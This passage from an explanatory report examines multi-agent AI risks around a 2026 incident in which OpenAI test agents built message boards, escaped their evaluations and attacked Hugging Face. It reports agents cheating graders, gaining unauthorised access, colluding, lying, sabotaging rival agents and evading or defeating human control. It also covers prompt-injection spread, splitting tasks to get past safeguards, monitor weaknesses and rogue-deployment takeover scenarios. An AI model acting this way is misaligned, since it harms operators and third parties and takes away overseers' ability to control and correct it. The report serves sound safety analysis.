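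| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful habits | OpenAI believes its training reinforced the use of improvised channels |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Agents flooded a shared queue with millions of requests |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on promises or identities | Anyone could post under any name on OpenAI's message board |
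| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | New abilities have appeared, but new goals remain unproven |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents create new ways to attack and new targets | Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |

Anderson thinks recent incidents have confirmed the 2025 report's warning that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals. Anderson is right about capabilities, but the claim about goals is much less certain, because the OpenAI agents' individual goals explain most of what they did. The 2025 report gave a case study for every risk factor except emergent agency, and its writers knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents at the time.

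### Pooled discoveries

When agents share what they find, each can use the others' discoveries. In July, a stuck agent could continue by using a method another had posted, even if neither cared about the group.

Anthropic measured the benefit of coordination in its forum experiment, described earlier. The 45 agents, running the model Mythos Preview, found 266 security flaws with 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. Agents that searched independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's discoveries were elsewhere. In the core code alone, the group found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure, and because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, chance could account for much of the remaining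 gap.

The two methods had only 12 discoveries in common, so using both would find more flaws than using either alone.

Anderson argues that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination than this test suggests. A single agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attack may need to combine several flaws in different places. An agent that finds one kind of flaw can also tell others to look for the same kind, and a group working in parallel can do more before defenders respond.

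Agents are often bad at pooling information, though. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also held facts the others lacked, and these favoured the better option when combined. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Because the strongest model did much better than the others, groups will probably become more capable as models improve, even if nobody trains them to cooperate.

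Splitting work between agents can also get around safeguards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and others that used a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each produced a certain kind of insecure code less than 3% of the time on its own. When the experimenters divided the work between them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Anderson describes a similar real attack, in which the goal came entirely from a hacking group known as GTG-1002. The group had Anthropic's model Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

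The simplest protection is to remove shared channels that the agents' tasks don't require. Where agents need to share work, somebody has to monitor the group as a whole. Anderson cites research by Makins and others in which checking each agent's record separately failed to catch harmful jobs that an attacker had divided among several agents. Developers would also need to test groups of agents before releasing a model, which they rarely did as of August 2026.

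### Instructions and habits that spread

An agent receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues argue in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that it therefore cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a web page or message, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that follows the instruction may then pass it on to other agents.

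In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that such instructions could copy themselves from agent to agent like a computer virus. They proposed tagging messages between agents, which significantly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards. Gu and others (2024) found that a single manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, and that the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps.

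One agent can also persuade another to adopt a harmful idea. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with teams of six agents that shared a programming project. They gave one agent an ideology and instructions to spread it, at first only through direct messages. The other five had ordinary instructions to write code. After each agent had taken 30 turns, an AI judge read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology.

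The researchers had a model produce many variants of the first agent's instructions, kept those that spread well, and repeated the process. The results still depended heavily on which model the agents ran and which idea was being spread. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. In one team, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a project to preserve whale sounds.

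Spread was much weaker when the first agent could contact only one colleague, which then had to persuade the rest. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible. Adding a brief warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

The warning is easy to add, but it may not work against less obvious influence. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Weckbecker and others (2026) studied a form of spread in which an infected agent shifts the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. Anderson expects this to be much harder to filter or monitor, because there may be no suspicious message to find.

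A goal planted in a shared file can spread to other agents even if the first agent to read the file doesn't adopt it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examined 12 runs in which agents encountered a planted goal in shared files. In one run, an agent read a planted file and did not adopt the goal, but the file stayed in the workflow and three more agents read it. One of them adopted the goal after reading only that file. Somebody therefore has to remove the file even when a check shows that the first agent is unaffected.

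In these runs, an agent's position in the network affected when it encountered the goal but had little effect on whether it then adopted it. Agents whose files many others read usually adopted the goal earlier, largely because the schedule gave them earlier turns. Isolating the best-connected agents might therefore delay the goal's spread without preventing it.

Shapira and colleagues studied a less controlled setting, in which twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own computers. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write rules for the chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later additions led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server.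 Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, so the researcher might have been able to influence that agent too.

The same contact between agents could also spread caution. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but another agent, Mira, agreed to it. After they exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher might be manipulating them, and they agreed on a stricter policy. In another case, however, two agents reassured each other about their owner's identity by relying on the account that an attacker might have taken over. Agreement between agents provides little protection when they share an unchecked assumption.

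These are individual cases, and the researchers did not measure how often such attacks succeed. The agents also resisted several attempts, including one to make an agent broadcast hidden instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents and found that four design changes cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work would be 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58%.

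Errors can also spread without an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions using only the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Current models would probably lose less information, but agents that work from one another's summaries can still build on an error that none of them introduced deliberately. If the original source remains available, a later agent can check the summary against it.

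These problems are harder to handle when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may be unable to see how an error or a malicious instruction reached its agents from another organisation's agents. They also cite a warning that agents could reword an instruction as they pass it on, and a search for the original text would then miss the later versions.

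### Failures that happen together

Copies of one model can fail at the same time without any contact. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake. On average, one agent will make it. If the mistakes are independent, the number will almost always be four or fewer. But if every copy makes the same choice, there is a 99% chance that none will make the mistake and a 1% chance that all 100 will. Testing one agent gives a 1% failure rate in both cases, so it can't reveal the danger of a large failure.

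Anthropic saw agents quickly overload a system when they had to submit jobs through a connection with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Repeating a request can make sense for an agent trying to get its own job accepted, but when every agent does it, hardly any jobs get through.

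In another experiment, agents that could talk to one another played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. When a different group had to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar problems. Communication did not prevent either outcome.

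Shared failures also weaken monitoring. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 5% of cases and a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions. If the two are independent, a harmful action gets through in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If the monitor is a copy of the same model and misses exactly the harmful actions that the agent attempts, one gets through in all 5% of cases. Real cases will usually fall in between. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably one from a different family.

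Developers may have good evidence that a model does not secretly pursue a harmful goal wherever it runs. Anderson warns that thousands of copies could still fail suddenly if they meet the same trigger in a shared environment.

Using different models for different agents helps only partly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also suggests introducing new models gradually and watching for agents that start to behave alike. For an overloaded queue, limiting how often each agent can send requests would probably help more than using different models.

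### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so, if each finds it more profitable not to cut prices as long as its rivals don't either. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it predates today's agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where only two stations competed, the algorithms raised margins by 28%. In the pricing game described earlier, Anthropic's agents similarly matched prices through a public listings board.

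*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules can prevent this. Two agents ran competing firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm could make two products. The agents could not message each other, but they saw the prices, quantities and profits from the past 30 rounds and kept notes on their plans.

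An earlier experiment by Lin and others, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, shows why firms in this position might divide the market. The price of each product was

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total quantity that both firms produced. Suppose that the first firm can make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and that the second firm's costs are the other way round. If each firm chooses its best quantities given what the other produces, both make both products. If they divide the market, each makes only its cheaper product.

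| | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 0.54 | 1 |

Both firms earn more by dividing the market, while customers pay more and get less. The last row is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With competition, the firms' shares of each product are about 64% and 36%, so the index is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54. When one firm supplies all of a product, the index is 1, or 86% above the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues classified collusion as severe if concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level, if specialisation in one product was more than 150% above it, or if both exceeded somewhat lower limits.

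The experiments used three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were 90 runs for each set of rules.

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban on collusion | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion either, so this remedy for correlated failures may do little here.

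An ordinary computer program enforced the third set of rules by checking public market data for signs of collusion. It first warned firms, then fined them 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could also suspend them. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The agents didn't need to care about competition for this to work, because the fines made collusion less profitable.

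The program based its penalties partly on concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure success, so agents might have learned to stay below its thresholds while still restricting output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may invite such evasion. The results also come from a market with only two firms. A firm might also specialise because it never properly tried making its costlier product, rather than because it expected its rival to show restraint.

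Training can affect collusion too. Anderson describes a simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to protect Claude from exploitation by other agents. The behaviours disappeared when Anthropic omitted this training for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Influence campaigns that organise themselves

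People running an influence campaign have traditionally had to tell each account what to post and when. AI agents may work much of this out for themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these agents had views that fitted the campaign.

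The researchers compared three degrees of organisation. In the first, the campaign agents had the same aim but did not know which other agents shared it. In the second, they knew one another's identities. In the third, they also met every five rounds to discuss results and propose strategies, which a separate agent condensed into a common plan. The researchers ran each version three times, with 50 rounds per run.

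| Measure | Common aim only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity in what campaign agents reposted (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average number of posts in a chain that a campaign post started | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

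Agents that only knew who their teammates were, and had no discussion with them, supported one another about as much as agents that planned together. This knowledge also produced about 60% of the total increase in reposts by ordinary users. The agents often said they reposted a teammate's post because it was already popular or to show support.

The campaign's wider influence was modest. Comments from ordinary users stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% to 54%, but the share varied so much across the three runs of the first version that chance could explain the difference. The simulated users were also language models, which may copy a popular hashtag more readily than people do.

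The agents' common aim came from their instructions, so the simulation does not show a group developing a goal of its own. It suggests that a person could start a campaign with a short instruction and a list of accounts. Hiding the list from the agents would do little to prevent this, since the people who run a campaign decide what information its agents receive.

Social networks are in a better position to respond. Even without knowing one another, the campaign agents were more than twice as similar in what they reposted as ordinary users were. A platform could use this pattern to find accounts for closer inspection. But the study did not test such detection against agents that try to avoid it, and unrelated agents running the same model may also repost similar content.

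Agents with access to real accounts can spread false claims without a network of supporters. Shapira and colleagues report that a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash and told it about an invented threat from a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on a social network for agents. Ash was following what looked like a legitimate order, so requiring stronger proof of the owner's identity might have stopped this.

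### Conflict over incompatible tasks

Agents can also do damage because they fail to cooperate. Anthropic placed three copies of the same Claude model on separate computers and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth computer in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the test. Researchers ran it 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time.

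With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Each agent was trying to finish its assigned job and had no other reason to harm the others.

More capable models were better at ending the conflict, but they did not always avoid it. Of the runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. But Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In a real system, a lockout could interrupt a service or destroy work even if a truce followed.

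A companion to the market study, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that better communication can prevent miscoordination but cannot remove conflict, which follows from each agent pursuing its own interests. Anthropic's results fit this only partly. Agents sometimes stopped fighting once they understood that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Much of the damage therefore came from a misunderstanding, even though the tasks were incompatible.

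A truce does not guarantee that users get what they want. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest over which language produced the fastest program. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

An operator can prevent most of this before the agents start by checking whether their tasks conflict and giving only one agent permission to change the program. If several agents need access, they should know about one another and have an easy way to ask a person which order takes priority. No agent should be able to disable another's account.

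## Added risks if the group pursues a goal of its own, and how to respond

If agents shared a collective goal, newcomers could continue unfinished work, and stopping the busiest agent would only lead another to take its place. Agents might also put the group before the people they work for. An agent repairing a program for a firm might use half its budget to keep a message board running for other agents, and the firm would get a worse repair without knowing why.

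Programs that restart themselves can also keep work going after an agent stops, and they need no collective goal to do so. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel quotes Hugging Face's description of a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes", which the company could remove only by wiping and rebuilding a core part of its systems. An operator should therefore look for leftover programs, files and logins before concluding that a group is continuing its own project.

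### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that unsanctioned groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument relies on three processes, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection. It loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

Agents with ambitious goals are more likely than others to try to form groups, because they need more computing power and access than they have and so are more likely to get stuck working alone. If 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals, and 90% of them get stuck compared with 2% of the rest, then 90 ambitious agents and 198 others look for help. Ambitious agents make up 31% of those seeking partners, although they are only 1% of the population.

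The result depends heavily on how often ordinary agents get stuck. If faulty tasks stop 20% of them, 1,980 ordinary agents seek partners, and the ambitious share of those seeking partners falls to about 4%. The OpenAI case was more like this, since most of the agents on the board had tasks that no model had solved. Anderson expects the agents that still get stuck as models improve to be mostly the ambitious ones. But a better model can't solve an impossible task, so this will happen only if developers also repair their tasks. Repairs would still be worthwhile, because they would cut the number of agents seeking partners in the example from 2,070 to 288.

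Drift occurs within a group. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals will want more influence and try harder to win others over. Anderson considers this more speculative and acknowledges that the OpenAI agents kept to the modest aim of passing their evaluation. It is also unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily when agents promote them no harder than other goals. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, devotion to whales spread more easily than AI supremacy did.

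A group of agents can become more dangerous while its goal stays the same. In the July projects, the agents' methods were much more ambitious than their aim. The projects ran for days, while Cotra says that a typical case of cheating a year earlier took minutes and that the most ambitious case METR had described before involved a single agent working for hours. Agents also worked on getting better internet access because it might be useful for many projects, although they had no specific plan for it.

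Selection concerns which groups survive. Anderson notes that the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, and argues that repeated removals will leave groups that are more covert and persistent, and thus more ambitious. The step from persistence to ambition is weak because a group can persistently pursue a trivial aim. The rebuilt board is also poor evidence of selection, because selection requires several groups that differ and pass on their differences, whereas here a model that had trained while the first board was in use made another.

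The argument is stronger for secrecy. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July were easy to notice, and OpenAI soon shut them down. A less conspicuous group might have lasted longer. Cotra describes a similar effect when a company shelves a misbehaving model and tries a different training method, because the new model may still have the problem but not show it. Anderson adds that accounts of the incident will probably reach future training data and could teach models to form swarms, but doesn't expect a large effect.

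### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents may not accept human control even if each of its members does. This can happen even when all the agents want the same outcome as the human.

In their model, each agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. An agent is corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as either alternative. It doesn't know how valuable its action would be, but has an estimate with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The human knows the true value but sometimes chooses badly, and β measures how often. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, a lone agent is corrigible when

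|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent gains a lot from the human's knowledge when it is uncertain, but the human's mistakes matter more when it is confident. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two agents that each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table lists the value the first agent expects, then the value the second expects.

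| | Second launches | Second waits | Second cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent cancels its campaign, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so it is corrigible on its own. The same is true of the second agent. But if the second agent waits, the first does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39), and the second agent's best reply is then to launch as well (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching without permission is the only combination in which neither agent would want to switch. If an agent waited, the manager could choose to run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects would lose money.

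Corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are, if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum is enough to break this guarantee. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, so it waits. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15 and the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55, and it no longer waits.

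The model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. They answer to one human, their beliefs never change, and each knows what the other believes. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days, so the result doesn't show what they would have done if someone had tried to stop them. Copies of one AI model with the same information would also be less likely to hold such opposite views of the two campaigns.

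Communication would help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each agent does better by waiting if it trusts the other to wait, so a credible promise would be enough. A promise would not help in the advertising example, because the first agent launches even when it knows the second will wait. The firm could instead make it impossible to launch without the manager's approval, which would work whatever the agents believed.

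Groups can also behave less ethically than their members would alone. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen and others compared organisations of AI agents with single agents on consultancy and software tasks. The organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, and human raters also found their proposals less ethical. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only part of the gap, because their completed work was also less harmful. In the organisations, specialists improved on one agent's first proposal, which may have made it more profitable without giving anyone the job of questioning it. The tasks set the business goals, so the study is evidence that groups can make worse decisions, but not that they develop goals of their own.

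### Cotra's forecast and the replies

Cotra's main worry is a rogue deployment, meaning agents running on a company's computers without anyone at the company knowing. The July agents had fixed budgets, and the investigators think they lacked the permissions to start more agents. A later group with those permissions could start copies whose only job was to help it. It could then recruit each new model the company produced, tamper with that model's training data and weaken the systems meant to detect the group. If the company also handed more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces came to depend on its models, the group could gain real power.

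Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra's post from late August 2026, which predicts that leading agents will "likely be capable" of establishing a rogue deployment in six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was quite likely unless security improved dramatically. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do, and it doesn't predict when a takeover would happen. Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident "feels like" more than half of the way to a takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, so the remark is better read as a judgment of how quickly things have changed.

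The case supports some steps of the scenario better than others. Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and a later model used what earlier agents had left. But the agents hardly thought about human overseers, whom a covert group would have to deceive for months. Cotra thinks this indifference may change easily. The agents worked hard to fool an automated checker because they had read about one, so they might have tried to fool people if they had read that people check the results. Researchers could test this by giving agents a different description of how the evaluation works, in an environment with no access to real systems.

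Patel finds the basic scenario very concerning but thinks AI may not greatly accelerate AI research until the 2030s, later than the scenario assumes. Cotra replies that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but that the group could also wait. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, attributes the explosive reaction partly to commentators' long exposure to stories about AI escaping human control. Newport also objects to the language that Patel and others have used, but different language would not change the agents' access to OpenAI's systems.

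Others took the incident as a reason to slow down. In July, nearly 1,400 technology workers had asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models. According to Platformer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed the request, later wrote that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. Some investors said the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to shape regulation in their favour. The companies may well have that interest, but it does not make Clark's forecast wrong.

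### How OpenAI detected and stopped the agents

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signals the company missed or failed to act on.

On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before and kept using them until the store crashed on 4 July.

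After the crash, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a break-in. They removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. However, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, but the responders of 27 June had seen it, and their knowledge apparently did not reach those leaders.

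When tests resumed, the agents still had impossible tasks and a store they could write to. They got back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and began the second board later that day. OpenAI had closed particular routes but had not removed the agents' reason to look for others.

The next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, led to a much broader response, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tool. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym and cut research runs off from outside networks. They found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of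 these credentials, which helped the companies see that they were investigating the same attack.

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work involving the persistent model's family and locked away the models. It stopped all training and use of the persistent model and its derivatives on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use. A company that wants to stop a group of agents therefore needs a complete list of saved models and where each one is running.

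OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type, and plans to escalate cases of unauthorised coordination between agents.

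The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and people let the run continue. The new rule for pausing may therefore matter more than better detection. If it had applied on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the run by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the secrets.

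### Choosing a remedy

The table pairs each explanation for the agents' behaviour with a remedy.

| Diagnosis | Main remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel behaviour | Repair the task or setting that leads agents to act alike | Another faulty task has the same effect |
| Convention or copied conduct | Remove the examples and start new agents without them | Models that trained on the examples bring the habit back |
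| Cooperation for individual ends | Repair impossible tasks and close unneeded channels | Stuck agents find another channel |
| Deference learned in training | Change the training so that agents check who may give them orders | Agents become too stubborn to correct |
| Members' collective goal | Stop all the members together, then retrain or replace the model | Other copies keep the goal |
| Group agent | Also remove the files, logins and roles that hold the group together | Agents that pass individual tests form a new group |

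When the diagnosis is uncertain, it makes sense to start with steps that help in several cases. Closing a channel is quick, and fixing impossible tasks removes a reason to cheat whether agents work alone or together. For the OpenAI agents, whose behaviour mostly fits individual goals and learned deference, fixing tasks and changing training should help more than looking for a leader.

OpenAI admits that it can't easily guarantee that every training task is solvable, because of the scale of its training and occasional faults in its systems. Agents therefore need an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Telling them to do this may not be enough, since many agents in Vaid's experiments cheated despite such an instruction. Developers would also have to make sure that honestly reporting an impossible task did not score worse than cheating successfully.

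Cotra advises developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, rather than reward it in some tasks and punish it in others. Keeping monitoring separate from rewards is also important. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 training runs and a monitor catches 80. If the developer discards those 80 and trains on the rest, the training data still includes the 20 cheating runs that the monitor missed. Cotra suggests repairing the tasks and perhaps returning to a version of the model from before the cheating began.

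OpenAI's plan only partly follows this advice. The company intends to improve its tasks and graders, but also to add reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. Anderson warns that adding another AI grader won't solve the problem while bad behaviour still earns high rewards, because models will learn to hide it or even collude against the grader. The extra reward models are therefore safest as a supplement to repaired tasks.

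A way to report problems to people could help with any of the diagnoses. One of the few OpenAI agents that considered raising the alarm wrote, "We can notify? No user." But someone has to read the reports. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody actively monitored it. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the method spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents then challenged the cheating without outside intervention.

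Agents in the experiment used communication to spread the cheat, but closing every channel would also have made it harder for them to object. A monitored channel that records who wrote each message would preserve some of their ability to object.

Investigators should examine the group as well as its members, because a search for the worst offenders can miss the agents that assign the work. OpenAI plans to expand its training and testing for agents that interact. These tests should include groups that mix old and new agents and have leftover files.

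### What suppressing cooperation would cost

Agents that can't work together would be less useful. The organisations Shen and others studied were better at business tasks than single agents, and a message board helped some of the models Eichhorn and colleagues tested. OpenAI trains agents to divide up work because this makes them faster, and says communication between agents is not inherently a problem.

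Training against one kind of failure can encourage another. According to Anderson, agents that learn to cooperate fully may defer too easily to a group. If developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution, agents may exaggerate what they did or hide their work so that others can't take credit. Agents that learn to resist manipulation may hold on to their current goal so firmly that they become harder to correct. This is a risk for OpenAI's plan to make agents resist messages from unverified sources. The training would need to include cases where an agent should change course because an authorised person asks.

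Limiting particular channels avoids some of these drawbacks. An operator can give agents an official tool for joint tasks, switch it off for independent ones, and prevent agents from writing to shared systems that they only need to read. In the OpenAI case, agents needed to download software from the store but not to leave files or create folders there.

Stopping evaluations altogether would have bigger drawbacks. Cotra says there was pressure to end cybersecurity tests after the incident, but argues that ending them would leave developers ignorant of what their models can do. The better response is to run the tests in safer environments.

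### Outside investigation and official reactions

The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Platformer points out that the law didn't require the company to publish so much detail, and that it also gave researchers access voluntarily. Cotra says the industry has no standard process for tracking and reporting such incidents. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard about the attack. The investigators did not examine the agents' later control of a research cluster, which may be the more serious event for anyone worried about a rogue deployment.

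METR is trying out a wider programme in which its staff work at AI companies to investigate incidents, test monitoring systems and estimate how fast the technology is advancing. It also wants to examine whether training rewards agents for fooling monitors. Companies could publish their general training principles and let outside experts check the details, which would protect some trade secrets. But METR has no legal authority, so a company can refuse.

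Patel worries that a poorly informed government inspection would be useless or even harmful, for example if it pushed companies to train models in ways that hide problems. Cotra shares this concern and says some people in Washington want to punish the model, although punishing agents for failing impossible tasks was part of what went wrong. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have skilled staff but can't match the companies' pay.

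Officials have begun to use their existing powers. In late August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the European Union is also investigating. This is weak evidence, because an AI wrote the entry's summary and the summary gives no details of the investigation.

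Requests to preserve documents are especially useful in a case like this one because investigators need the channel contents, transcripts and saved models together, but a company may have good security reasons to delete some of them or restrict access to them. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing, so other companies may soon have to decide whether to keep such records.
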